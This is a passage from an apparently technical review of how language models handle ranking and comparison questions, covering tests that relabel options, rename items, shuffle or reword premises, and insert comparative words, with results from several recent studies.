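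This task closely resembles a question about a given ranking, because the prompt contains everything needed to answer. A model that ignored the scores would be wrong about three times in four, so on the mixture account the 24 versions ignored them in at most about 9% of replies on average. A strong preference among meaningless codes can evidently disappear when the model has a reason to choose one.

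The third test used 60 reasoning questions, on subjects such as dates and the order of objects. Each model was given the original of each question, a relabelled version, a reordered version and an exact repeat. Relabelling changed the letters from A, B, C, D, E to B, C, D, E, A, and reordering moved the last option, with its letter, to the front. The table shows how much more often answers changed with relabelling or reordering than on the exact repeat, in percentage points.

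| Versions tested | Including | Relabelled | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 16.6 |
| 13 | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The request settings differed between the groups, so the table can't show why the last group was so much steadier. Reasoning is a likely explanation, since o3 and GPT-5 reason before they answer, while the GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 versions can skip it.

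Many of the answers that changed were no less accurate than before. On the 50 questions with objective answers, relabelling changed 95 of 498 answers in the group of ten, while the exact repeat changed 26. Of the 95 answers changed by relabelling, 26 went from right to wrong, 31 from wrong to right, and 38 from one wrong answer to another. GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 both before and after relabelling, but five of its correct answers became wrong and five wrong ones became correct. In the group of 13, relabelling changed two of 644 answers, and the exact repeat changed one.

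Satla and Nagaraj also checked whether the models with the strongest preferences in arbitrary choices changed more answers on the reasoning questions. Across 17 versions the association was weak, at 0.04 for relabelling and 0.17 for reordering, and both margins of error included zero. A model's leaning towards one code is therefore a poor guide to whether it will misjudge Ana's preferences. The leaning matters more when her ranking leaves two foods tied or unranked.

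### Item names as cues

The names of the ranked items can also suggest an order. The agents in the 2025 benchmark by Hosseini and colleagues have names like M1, M2, W1 and W2. In one sample prompt, W2's ranking is M1, M3, M4, M5, M2, and the model has to name her "1-most preferred agent". The answer is M1, so a model could get it right just by matching the 1 in the question to the 1 in the name. If the question were about her fourth choice, the same rule would give M4, but the correct answer would be M5.

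Comparisons have a similar weakness, because a model may simply pick the item with the lower number. In a random ranking, this rule is right about half the time, so it doesn't raise the model's average accuracy, but it can cause errors that look like carelessness. Satla and Nagaraj found four explanations in which Command R treated A1's low number as a sign of priority, although they had stated in the prompt that the labels meant nothing. Models have also put unranked items in alphabetical order (see the first section).

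The *renaming test* checks for this kind of reliance. The tester exchanges names throughout the prompt, in both the ranking and the question, and checks that the answer changes name to match. If x is the prompt, f(x) the model's answer and π the exchange of names, the requirement is

f(π(x)) = π(f(x)).

This is the neutrality requirement described earlier. Swapping the names "rice" and "pasta" makes "pasta" the correct answer, with the same rank, position and letter that "rice" had. So the test detects a model that always says "rice", but not one that always picks the first option. To detect both, a tester can run the four-prompt grid before and after the swap, using eight prompts in total.

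The test is stronger with numbered names. The tester numbers the items from best to worst in one prompt and from worst to best in another. A model that always picks the lower number will be right on every comparison in the first prompt and wrong on every comparison in the second.

*Names Don't Matter* (2026) scores renaming tests with a measure called *alpha-covariance*. It reverses the renaming in each answer, counts the distinct answers that remain, and calculates

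1 − (distinct answers − 1) / (versions tested − 1).

A score of 1 means the model gave the same answer in every version. The measure suits long outputs, such as a full ranking, better than a choice between two foods. If a model chooses rice in nine of ten versions and pasta in one, it scores 1 − 1/9 = 0.89, the same as if it chose each food five times. For Ana's question, accuracy under each naming is more informative.

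### What renaming has done on other tasks

No published study appears to have swapped the item names within a given ranking and compared the answers. Hosseini and colleagues renamed the two groups from men and women to workers and tasks, but kept the numbers.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to testing whether models rely on item names. Its models read separate comparisons that put between 4 and 1,024 named people in order, then answered a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. The names were random with respect to the true order, so a cue such as alphabetical order couldn't raise a model's overall score. But to find out whether models use such a cue, a tester has to give them the same problem under different names.

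Tests on other tasks suggest that names can affect models' answers. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 3,091 pairs of logically equivalent problems and found the models particularly sensitive to changes in the symbols. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), models answered 508 questions about stories before and after the characters were renamed. The accuracy of four models fell by an average of 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points, while a model trained for the task kept its accuracy. The test averaged results over two sets of new names and left out questions whose answers depended on a name, but the original names may still have prompted models to draw on what they had learned about the characters.

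A model may do worse after renaming because the new names are harder to work with, so a drop doesn't prove that it had relied on the old names. In *ALIAS* (2026), a study of models that write formal descriptions of software, renaming lowered correctness by 4.9 percentage points even on tasks that the model had never seen, so memory of the original names can't explain the drop.

A tester working with rankings can avoid this difficulty by swapping the existing names instead of inventing new ones. Both versions of Ana's prompt then contain the same words, so neither has harder names.

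Because the 2025 benchmark uses numbered names, anyone with the models' replies could run a first check without any new prompts. They could compare accuracy on questions where preferring the lower number gives the correct answer with accuracy on questions where it doesn't. If the two differ by more than chance, the numbers probably influenced the answers.

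## Shuffling the statements that give the ranking

A model can compare two foods in a best-to-worst list just by finding their positions. If the prompt instead gives the ranking as separate statements, the model has to link them, and the order of the statements affects how easily it can do that.

### Ana's premises in three orders

To learn that Ana prefers rice to pasta, a reader must combine the statements that she prefers rice to curry and curry to pasta. The table shows the four statements about her preferences in three orders, along with the food each of three cues favours. Wrong answers are in bold.

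| Order | Ana prefers... | Mentioned first | Mentioned most recently | More stated wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | soup to rice, rice to curry, curry to pasta, pasta to beans | rice | **pasta** | tie |
| Backward | pasta to beans, curry to pasta, rice to curry, soup to rice | **pasta** | rice | tie |
| Shuffled | curry to pasta, soup to rice, pasta to beans, rice to curry | **pasta** | rice | tie |

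The forward order is the easiest to pass without using the preference relation. The foods first appear in rank order, so a model that always picks the food mentioned first is right on all ten possible comparisons, and a perfect score doesn't show that it linked the premises. The same rule is right on only one comparison in the backward order and six in the shuffled order. Picking the most recently mentioned food is right on none in the forward order, nine in the backward order and four in the shuffled order.

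Shuffling the premises can't detect a model that counts how many stated comparisons each food wins, because the counts are the same in every order. Each food except beans wins one, so this rule is right on the four comparisons that involve beans and ties on the other six. With guesses on the ties, it would score about 70%.

### A cue that replaces the relation, or a search that fails

If a model's accuracy drops when the premises are shuffled, it may have been choosing the first-mentioned food, which happened to be correct in the forward order. Or it may have been searching for the chain of premises that connects the two foods, and making more errors when the premises it needed were far apart. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* that even a sound search can fail, because every extra step is another chance for error.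 Sorting the premises would raise accuracy in both cases, but only the searching model would be using Ana's preferences.

The pattern of errors can show whether a model is following a cue or failing in its search. A model that follows a cue errs towards the cued food, so its accuracy can fall below 50% when the cue favours the wrong one. Errors from a failed search don't consistently favour either food. The model may guess, or it may declare the two foods incomparable, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B did with long chains in the 2026 Penn State study.

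The forward and backward orders differ in both the direction of the chain and the food that comes first, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The 24 possible orders of Ana's premises allow a fairer comparison between two groups of four. In one group, the first and last premises both mention rice, and in the other they both mention pasta. The two premises needed for the answer are adjacent in half of each group and separated by one premise in the other half. "Rice to curry" also comes before "curry to pasta" in half of each group. The groups therefore differ in which food the first and last premises mention, but not in how scattered the chain is.

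Suppose a model finds the chain 90% of the time when the needed premises are together and 60% when they are apart. The gap would be this large only with longer chains than Ana's. The model's accuracy depends on what it does when it doesn't find the chain. The last row shows a model that ignores the chain in a fixed share of replies.

| What the model does | Rice first and last, steps together | Rice first and last, steps apart | Pasta first and last, steps together | Pasta first and last, steps apart |
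|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, and guesses at random if that fails | 95% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Searches, and takes the cued food if that fails | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Takes the cued food in 20% of replies and is otherwise right | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The middle row describes a model that uses the relation when it can find the chain and a heuristic when it can't, so it makes more cue errors when the premises are further apart.

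### Experiments on premise order

The best-known experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because its models are several generations old. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models a set of facts and "if X, then Y" rules and asked for a step-by-step proof of a conclusion. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the order of the rules matched the order in which the proof uses them. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of rules in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ana's forward premises would score 1 and her backward premises −1. The shuffled order in the table scores 0, because three of its six pairs agree with the forward order and three don't.

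The results below are for proofs that needed 12 rules, with no irrelevant rules in the prompt. A proof counted as correct only if every step was valid.

| Agreement with the proof (τ) | GPT-4-turbo: valid proof | GPT-4-turbo: wrongly rejected the conclusion | PaLM 2-L: valid proof | PaLM 2-L: wrongly rejected the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 0.5% | 88.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 10.5% | 74.5% | 1.5% |
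| 0 | 82.0% | 4.5% | 65.5% | 2.0% |
| −0.5 | 84.5% | 1.0% | 59.5% | 1.5% |
| −1 | 84.0% | 0.0% | 57.5% | 1.0% |

The two weaker models did far worse. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 30% in the forward order to 2% or less in every other order, and Gemini 1.0 Pro fell from 16.5% to almost zero. Adding irrelevant rules increased the order effect in both stronger models.

Every conclusion in the test was true, so no cue could favour a wrong one. The usual error was to invent a fact. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to apply rules in the order they appear, making up whatever fact it needs when the next rule doesn't apply yet. If they are right, the model still searched for a way to reach the conclusion, but the order of the text influenced that search.

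In the backward order, PaLM 2-L failed to produce a valid proof 42.5% of the time but wrongly rejected the conclusion only 1% of the time. If its faulty proofs still ended in the right conclusion, marking only the final answers rather than the whole proofs would have shown almost no order effect.

*ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing rankings. Models including GPT-4o and Gemini Pro read chains of statements about which things were larger, heavier or older, in forward, reversed or random order. Nearly all the models did worst with the random order. Simple cues don't easily explain this. Models that picked the first-mentioned item would have done worst with the reversed order, and models that picked the most recent one would have done worst with the forward order, with the random order in the middle in both cases. The result fits better with models searching for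 linked statements, which the forward and reversed orders both keep side by side. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether models guessed at random or used a cue when the search failed.

Order doesn't always have a visible effect. In *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025) gave two Llama and two GPT-OSS models 13,640 problems about made-up words, including chains of "more than" and "less than". They then repeated the whole set with the premises in random order, and performance didn't drop noticeably. But no chain needed more than five premises, and a random shuffle leaves the order of two premises unchanged half the time, so much of the set was no harder to follow than before. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reshuffling alone changed GPT models' accuracy by at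 most 1.4 points, although the original premises were already in random order.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that the order of logical statements affected reasoning models' accuracy, and that shuffling the statements improved accuracy in one family of problems. The paper's explanation is that related statements printed side by side formed a misleading pattern, which led models to commit too early to the wrong structure.

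A model that gives the same answer in every order may still represent the order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models chains of numerical rules, such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, in 50 orders. The more accurate models had internal states that distinguished the orders more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86, although the link was inconclusive for the longest chains after controlling for model size. A model might well need this information to find the next rule in the chain, so signs of premise order in its internal states are not evidence that it relies on a surface cue.

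### Errors with a direction

Two studies from 2025 found order effects that look less like a failed search, though neither used rankings. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, started from a theory that predicts which mistakes people make. Suppose people are told that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. They are then told that Sally has a king. Many conclude that Mary has an ace, which doesn't follow. According to the theory, they drop the second alternative too soon because Sally's king matches the first. If they hear about Sally's king first, they have no alternatives to drop yet.

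The researchers generated 383 problems that should produce such fallacies and gave them to 38 models. Reversing the premises turned between 20% and 88% of the fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, and the reduction in fallacies was statistically significant for 27 of the 38. Some fallacies would probably disappear if the problems were rerun in the original order. Still, the errors led to one particular wrong conclusion that the theory had predicted, as one would expect if the models had relied on a matching word instead of reasoning.

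Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on rules with exceptions. One problem asked whether it is reasonable to infer from "adults have driving licences" and "Mary doesn't have a driving licence" that Mary isn't an adult. On problems of this type, GPT-4o models did better when the premise about the individual came first, while GPT-4 Turbo models did worse. On another type, swapping the premises raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80%.

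These questions had only two premises, so there was no long chain to lose track of. But the correct answer was always "yes", so a score of 0% means Code Llama always answered "no". The new order may have made it more likely to answer "yes" without improving its reasoning. A tester who shuffles premises about Ana can avoid this problem by asking for the name of a food, or by making "yes" and "no" the correct answer equally often.

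### Scrambling the words inside a premise

A more drastic test scrambles the words within each statement. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas, 2024) did this with multiple-choice science questions that came with two facts, which together gave the answer. The larger Llama 2 model scored 90% when given the facts and worked examples of how to combine them, and 55% when given neither. But scrambling the words in both facts made little difference to this model or the other two tested.

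A model that scores well on scrambled text may be restoring the sentences and reasoning from them, or it may be matching words. If one fact shares a word with the question and the other shares a word with an answer option, a model can pick that option without understanding either sentence.

Mehrafarin and colleagues tested this by asking the models to put the words back in order. Llama 2 succeeded 10% of the time and Google's Flan-T5 21%. When they instead deleted the answer's keywords from the facts, accuracy fell by 14 to 34 points. Both results favour word matching, but neither is conclusive. A model could work out what a scrambled sentence meant without being able to reproduce it exactly, and deleting the keywords also removes information that a reasoning model would need.

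Newer results leave the same doubt. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) took models' written reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and shuffled the words. Models given the shuffled text still got 62% to 90% of the answers right, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the originals. The words mattered more than their order, but if the reasoning contained the final answer, a model could have copied it without following the steps.

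Rankings make the test easier to interpret. "Ana prefers rice to curry" and "Ana prefers curry to rice" contain the same words, so scrambling the words removes the direction of the preference, and no model can recover it. The scrambled premises still show which foods were compared. If every premise compares neighbours in a single strict ranking, a reader can work out that Ana's order is either soup, rice, curry, pasta, beans or the reverse. The reader can therefore tell that curry is third, but not whether she prefers rice to pasta.

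Scrambled premises are therefore useful as a control, though not as an invariance test. The prompt doesn't settle the comparison, and the correct reply is to say so. If the tester requires an answer anyway and the model is right much more than half the time across many rankings, it must be using something else, such as the names of the foods.

### Training on reordered premises

If the order of premises causes errors, an obvious remedy is to train models on premises in many orders. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, He, He and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on logic problems, with and without an extra copy of each problem with its premises shuffled. The table shows average accuracy over three sets of problems.

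| Model | Original order, trained without shuffled copies | Original order, trained with them | Shuffled order, trained without them | Shuffled order, trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.9% | 70.7% | 61.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.9% | 63.1% | 52.9% | 62.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% | 58.7% | 44.5% | 58.4% |

The extra training improved scores almost equally on the shuffled and original tests. If it had worked by removing a reliance on order, it should have helped more on the shuffled ones. Before that training, shuffling lowered these models' scores by two points at most, so there was little order effect to remove. The original order of the statements in the problems may not have followed the proofs closely.

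The shuffled copies raised accuracy even when the number of training steps was the same, so extra training doesn't fully explain the benefit. But the size of the benefit is uncertain. When the researchers varied how thoroughly they shuffled the copies, Mistral's accuracy on one set of problems went from 69% to 51% and back to 69% at neighbouring settings, which suggests that results vary a great deal between training runs.

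Even if training made a model's answers completely steady under shuffling, the model might still not be using the ranking. Training on shuffled statements makes "take the first-mentioned food" a poor rule, but "take the food with more stated wins" remains as useful as before. A model could switch from the first rule to the second and do equally well in every order.

To check for this, a tester should keep some kinds of perturbation out of training. One example is adding the premise "Ana prefers pasta to lentils", which makes the win-counting rule pick pasta. If training on shuffled premises also improves accuracy on prompts with this kind of change, the model has probably got better at using the relation. If accuracy improves only on prompts with shuffled premises, the model may have learned to ignore one cue while still relying on others.

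## Rewording the comparisons and the question

Rewording Ana's premises, unlike shuffling them, can change what each sentence means, so the tester also has to check that the meaning stays the same. For example, "Ana would choose rice over pasta" doesn't necessarily mean that she prefers rice, because she might choose it for being cheaper.

### When a rewording is equivalent

For each kind of rewording, the table gives the condition under which the correct answer stays the same or, if the question is reversed, switches to the other food.

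| Rewording | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Ana ranks rice above pasta" | Both phrases express the same strict comparison |
| Converse wording | "Pasta ranks below rice" | The foods trade places and the phrase turns around |
| Negation | "Ana does not prefer pasta to rice" | The prompt rules out ties and unranked pairs |
| Reversed question | "Which does she like less?" or "Which would she give up first?" | There is no tie, and only her ranking decides what she gives up |
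| Irrelevant text | "Ben prefers pasta to rice" | The text doesn't bear on how Ana ranks the two foods |

Replacing a word with a near-synonym can break an inference if the new word is slightly broader. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the premise "My car has four wheels" supports the conclusion "I own a car". If "vehicle" replaces "car" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, and a model that changes its answer to "unknown" is right. Synonyms in a chain of comparisons must also express the same relation. If Ana likes rice more than curry and finds curry healthier than pasta, nothing follows about how she ranks rice and pasta.

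A program can do much of the checking for a fixed set of phrases. In *A Semantic Parsing Algorithm to Solve Linear Ordering Problems*, Alkhairy, Homer and O'Connor (2025) compiled a table that translates common phrases about time, price, speed and the like into a few logical predicates. Their parser used it to solve every problem in a standard set of ordering puzzles without a language model. A tester could run both versions of a prompt through such a parser and compare the rankings, though this would miss any distinction missing from the table, such as that between preferring and choosing.

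Ties need more careful wording, because "Ana likes rice as much as pasta" can mean that she likes them equally or that she likes rice at least as much. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) reports that models got questions about such sentences wrong, apparently because the models took the sentences to mean "exactly equal". Writing "exactly as much" or "at least as much" in the prompt removes the ambiguity.

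Converse wording is the cleanest change because it states the same fact whether or not the ranking is complete. But the tester has to both swap the foods and turn the phrase around, and doing only one reverses the comparison.

Negation is less reliable because "Ana does not prefer pasta to rice" is also true if she ranks them equally or has no ranking of the two. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, point out a similar gap between "they should do it" and "they should not do it". Both are false if the action is allowed but not required, so someone can reject one without accepting the other.

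Equivalent negations can also differ in difficulty. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not". If a model fails on one negated form, the tester should try another before concluding that the model can't handle negation.

Ana's ranking is enough to answer the reversed question "which does she like less?" as long as there is no tie. It may not be enough to answer "which would she give up first?", because she might give up soup, her favourite, if she has plenty of it or if it goes badly with the rest of the meal.

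Reversing a question can also change its word order. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) varied the two separately, asking for either the larger or the smaller quantity and putting the quantities either after the comparison phrase ("Which is larger, x or y?") or before it ("Between x and y, which is larger?"). The same design gives four prompts for Ana, or eight with the foods in both orders.

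In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare real things, such as the lengths of rivers, using twelve prompts per pair. Six asked for the higher value and six for the lower, with each pair in both orders. They also selected questions so that order, fame and word associations favoured the right answer equally often and in every combination. Order was the strongest of these cues in all ten models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models were recalling facts instead of reading a ranking, but the balancing would work just as well for rankings, and a program can do it when writing the questions.

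Irrelevant text must not compare the two foods for Ana, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. "Ana had pasta yesterday" leaves her ranking unchanged, but a reader might reasonably take it into account if the question is what to order for her today.

### An ordering test with up to 1,024 names

Jize Jiang and ChengXiang Zhai tested converse wording in detail in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026), the study mentioned earlier in which models compare the two people at the ends of a long order. In its basic problem, the people stand in line, and the prompt states only the comparisons between neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The yes-or-no questions use "in front of" and "behind" equally often, and "yes" is the correct answer to half the questions with each phrase.

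For the second version of each problem, Jiang and Zhai rewrote some premises in converse wording ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffled both the premises and the list of names. They tested 200 pairs of prompts at each of nine sizes and sorted the results into three groups:

- **R** is the share of pairs with both answers right.
- **D** is the share with both answers wrong.
- **U** is the share with exactly one right, which is the flip rate for a yes-or-no question.

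These shares add up to 1. Average accuracy is R + U/2, and the share of pairs where the model gives the same answer to both versions is R + D. The table shows the results for all sizes together. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini ran at minimal reasoning effort, and the Qwen models ran with thinking mode off.

| Model | Original, correct | Reworded, correct | Both correct (R) | Same answer to both versions | Same answer to an exact repeat |
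|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 59.9% | 72.5% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 85.7% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% | 67.1% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Rewording hardly changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy, but the model got 278 pairs right only in the original wording and 314 right only in the new one. Much of this is noise, because its answer also changed on about a quarter of exact repeats. GPT-4.1 was much more consistent, but its answers still changed more than three times as often between the two wordings as on an exact repeat.

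The second version differs from the first in both wording and order, so Jiang and Zhai also tested each change separately on the two strongest models.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1, correct | GPT-5, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact repeat) | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Premises reshuffled | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Half the premises in converse wording | 90.3% | 84.8% |
| All premises in converse wording | 84.1% | 82.4% |
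| All in converse wording and reshuffled | 84.1% | 82.9% |

Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from the wording. One possible cause is the rule described earlier for Ana, which treats the first name in each comparison as the winner. A model that always used this rule would fail almost every problem with all the premises rewritten, so these models didn't always use it. If GPT-4.1 used the rule in a share s of its replies, and those replies were as accurate as the rest on the original wording, its accuracy would fall from 0.931 to 0.931 − 0.862s, which matches the observed 0.841 when s is about 10%. The same calculation gives 13% for GPT-5. Both figures assume that the rule caused the whole drop, but some of it may have occurred because "behind" is harder for these models to process.

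The choice of words mattered as well as the direction. When Jiang and Zhai replaced front and behind with left and right in the same problems, GPT-4.1 scored higher on the reworded version (83.8%) than on the original (70.9%). On the original version it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. A tester who used only this pair of words might have concluded that converse wording helps.

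Jiang and Zhai prepared 31 such vocabularies and tested the Qwen models on all of them. They cover position, height, time, comparisons such as "older" and "richer", ranks such as "ranked higher", and invented words. On the original versions, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 87.2% with ordinary comparisons and 79.6% with words for places in a line. With an invented adjective, it scored 87.1% on problems about who was "more zorbic". But with the invented direction words "vorpward of" and "morpward of", it scored only 54.6% on the reworded problems, even though the prompt stated that one was the converse of the other. English grammar may explain the difference, since anyone who knows "more" and "less" can reverse "more zorbic than" without knowing what "zorbic" means. "Prefers" has no matching opposite of this kind, so "likes more" and "likes less" are worth testing alongside it.

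Training on reworded pairs didn't carry over to new words. Three trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B reached 100% on the vocabularies they had trained on. On "front" and "behind", which were left out of training, they gave the same answer to both versions 57% to 58% of the time, as the untrained model had. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised the figure to 73% in the better of two runs, but it reduced noise in the answers more than it reduced sensitivity to wording. Agreement on exact repeats rose from 65% to 94%, so the gap between rewording and repeating widened from about 7 points to 20.

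Jiang and Zhai also showed that a model can become more consistent but less accurate. They disabled four attention heads, small components that carry information between words, in Qwen3-8B. The model then gave the same answer to both wordings more often, up from 81% of the time to 93%, but its accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59% on the original wording and from 59.5% to 52% on the new one.

### The endpoint shortcut

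Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their question has a shortcut. The person at the front never appears behind anyone, nor the person at the back in front of anyone, and each appears in only one premise. A model can therefore use the one premise that mentions Amy, which puts her in front of Bob, to answer that she is in front of Dan at the far end, without following the chain between them.

The paper's sample prompt accidentally illustrates this. It lists eight people, and the question is whether Heather is in front of Michelle. The only premise about Heather puts her in front of someone, and the only premise about Michelle puts her behind someone, so the shortcut gives "yes". But one premise is "Mark is behind Donna" where the chain needs "Donna is behind Mark", so the premises form two branches and don't determine whether Heather is in front of Michelle. The error is probably confined to this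 example. If every rewritten premise contained it, fully rewritten prompts would have given the opposite order, and accurate models would have scored close to zero on them.

In Ana's ranking, the corresponding question is whether she prefers soup or beans. "Ana prefers soup to rice" is enough to suggest soup, because soup never loses a comparison. Asking about rice and pasta prevents this shortcut, because each food wins one stated comparison and loses another. A model that uses only "soup to rice" and "pasta to beans" wrongly chooses pasta, because rice loses the first comparison and pasta wins the second. It needs the two premises that mention curry to answer correctly.

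Few questions about a short ranking require a chain of premises and also leave out the first and last items. Of Ana's ten comparisons, seven involve soup or beans, which are at the ends of her ranking, and two of the other three appear as premises. Only rice against pasta remains. A ranking of n items has (n − 3)(n − 4)/2 such questions, so a ranking of ten has 21 among its 45 comparisons.

An earlier version of the test had a second shortcut because it listed the names in the same order as the line. Without any training on the task, Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% on the original wording with that list and 77.3% with a shuffled one, so it was using the list order.

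The endpoint shortcut also makes the results for reasoning models harder to interpret. Across the same nine sizes, GPT-5.4 was right on 77.1% of original problems without reasoning. With high reasoning effort, it was right on 99.9% and gave the same answer to both versions 99.4% of the time. But in this comparison the rewritten premises always came from the back end of the chain. The last person's only premise therefore began with that person's name, as in "Dan is behind Carl", which makes the shortcut easier to apply. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 82.6% on these reworded problems but 74.9% when the rewritten premises were spread at random.

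Jiang and Zhai also tried 2,048 names with the rewriting spread at random. High effort gave 94% on the original wording and 65% on the new wording. Since length and placement changed together, it isn't clear which caused the drop.

Because of the shortcut, a high score at 1,024 names may show only that a model can find one sentence among 1,023. The shortcut doesn't invalidate the finding about converse wording, because a model still has to read at least one premise in the right direction to use it.

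### Errors that follow the word in the question

The ordering study shows that wording changed answers, but not that any particular word drew answers toward it. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested for this effect. Its benchmark, MathComp, contains 300 scenarios, each with two short arithmetic problems, such as how long two people spend cleaning. The model has to classify the second person's total as more than, less than or equal to the first person's.

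Each scenario comes in 14 variants that all involve the same sums. A neutral wording has no comparative word. In the others, "more", "less" or "equal" appears either in a direct question ("Did Person A spend more...") or in a remark ("Person A often spends more..."). Each wording appears in two versions, one with the added sentence at the beginning of the prompt and one with it at the end.

Shafiei and colleagues measured the direction of the errors. For each answer y, they took the cases in which y was wrong and calculated how often the model gave it anyway:

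DirErr(y) = (cases where the model wrongly answered y) / (all cases where y was wrong)

The table converts their percentages into numbers of scenarios for two of the six models, which had to answer in one word. It covers the neutral variant and the direct questions, with the added sentence at the beginning, and counts every reply that wasn't an error as correct.

| Model | Word in the question | Correct | Wrongly "more" | Wrongly "less" | Wrongly "equal" |
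|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 101 | 135 | 64 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | More | 97 | 158 | 45 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Less | 121 | 12 | 167 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Equal | 121 | 94 | 84 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None | 127 | 56 | 29 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | More | 146 | 43 | 64 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Less | 141 | 51 | 62 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Equal | 129 | 11 | 42 | 118 |

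GPT-4o-mini was barely better than guessing in any wording, with accuracy between 32% and 40%, but the word "less" in the question raised its wrong "less" answers from 64 to 167 and nearly eliminated its wrong "more" answers. Sonnet's errors were almost the same whether the question contained "more" or "less", and only "equal" strongly biased its answers towards the word in the question. The overall finding, that errors drift towards the word in the prompt, therefore holds much better for some models and words than for others.

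Errors with a predictable direction are stronger evidence of a cue than a high flip rate. A model that picks one of three answers at random will change its answer on two thirds of questions even if the prompt stays the same. Harder wording also produces flips. But guessing doesn't explain why errors would move towards "less" when the question says "less" and towards "more" when it says "more". If they do, and the two versions differ in nothing else, the word itself affected the answers.

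When Shafiei and colleagues read step-by-step replies, they found that models often solved the problem and then described the result in the question's terms. If the second person spent more and the prompt stressed "less", a model might correctly write that the first person spent less, and then give "less" as its answer. In such cases the model compared the amounts correctly but reported the wrong side of the comparison.

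This explanation can't account for GPT-4o-mini's one-word answers. "Less" would have been wrong in 181 scenarios, 87 where the correct answer was "more" and 94 where the totals were equal. Confusing the two sides would produce a wrong "less" only where the correct answer was "more". Since GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered "less" 167 times, it must have done so in at least 80 of the 94 scenarios with equal totals.

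Asking models to work step by step brought most of the error rates below 30%. It worked better when they wrote freely than when they filled in separate fields for reasoning and answer, though the scoring may explain part of that difference. Another model read the free-text replies and worked out how the second person compared with the first, so "the first person spends less" would correctly count as "more". Models that filled in the answer field had to make that conversion themselves.

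To test a model on Ana's ranking, the tester can put a remark containing "more" or "less" before the question "Does Ana like rice more than pasta, less, or equally?" The preferred food should come first in half the questions and second in the other half, so that "more" and "less" are each correct half the time. The remark must not compare how much Ana likes different foods, because that would add another premise.

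### Paraphrases, logical rewrites and changes that should alter the answer

In a logical rewrite, the writer starts from a sentence's meaning and writes a new sentence, rather than rewording the original and trying to keep its meaning, as in a paraphrase. To make logical rewrites, Zhou and colleagues expressed each problem in formal logic, applied one of 20 rules that preserve the answer, and had a language model translate the result back into English. One rule turns "if P, then Q" into "either not P, or Q".

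They then audited 360 of the changed answers. GPT-5.4 flagged 54 rewrites as doubtful, and people who checked these found four with altered meanings. One other reply had been misread, so five of the 360 changes (1.4%) were false alarms. In the tests by Cho and colleagues, which included many ordinary paraphrases, about 40% of the changes were false alarms. The two audits aren't fully comparable, because people checked only the flagged cases in the first and all the sampled cases in the second, but the gap is large enough to favour logical rewrites.

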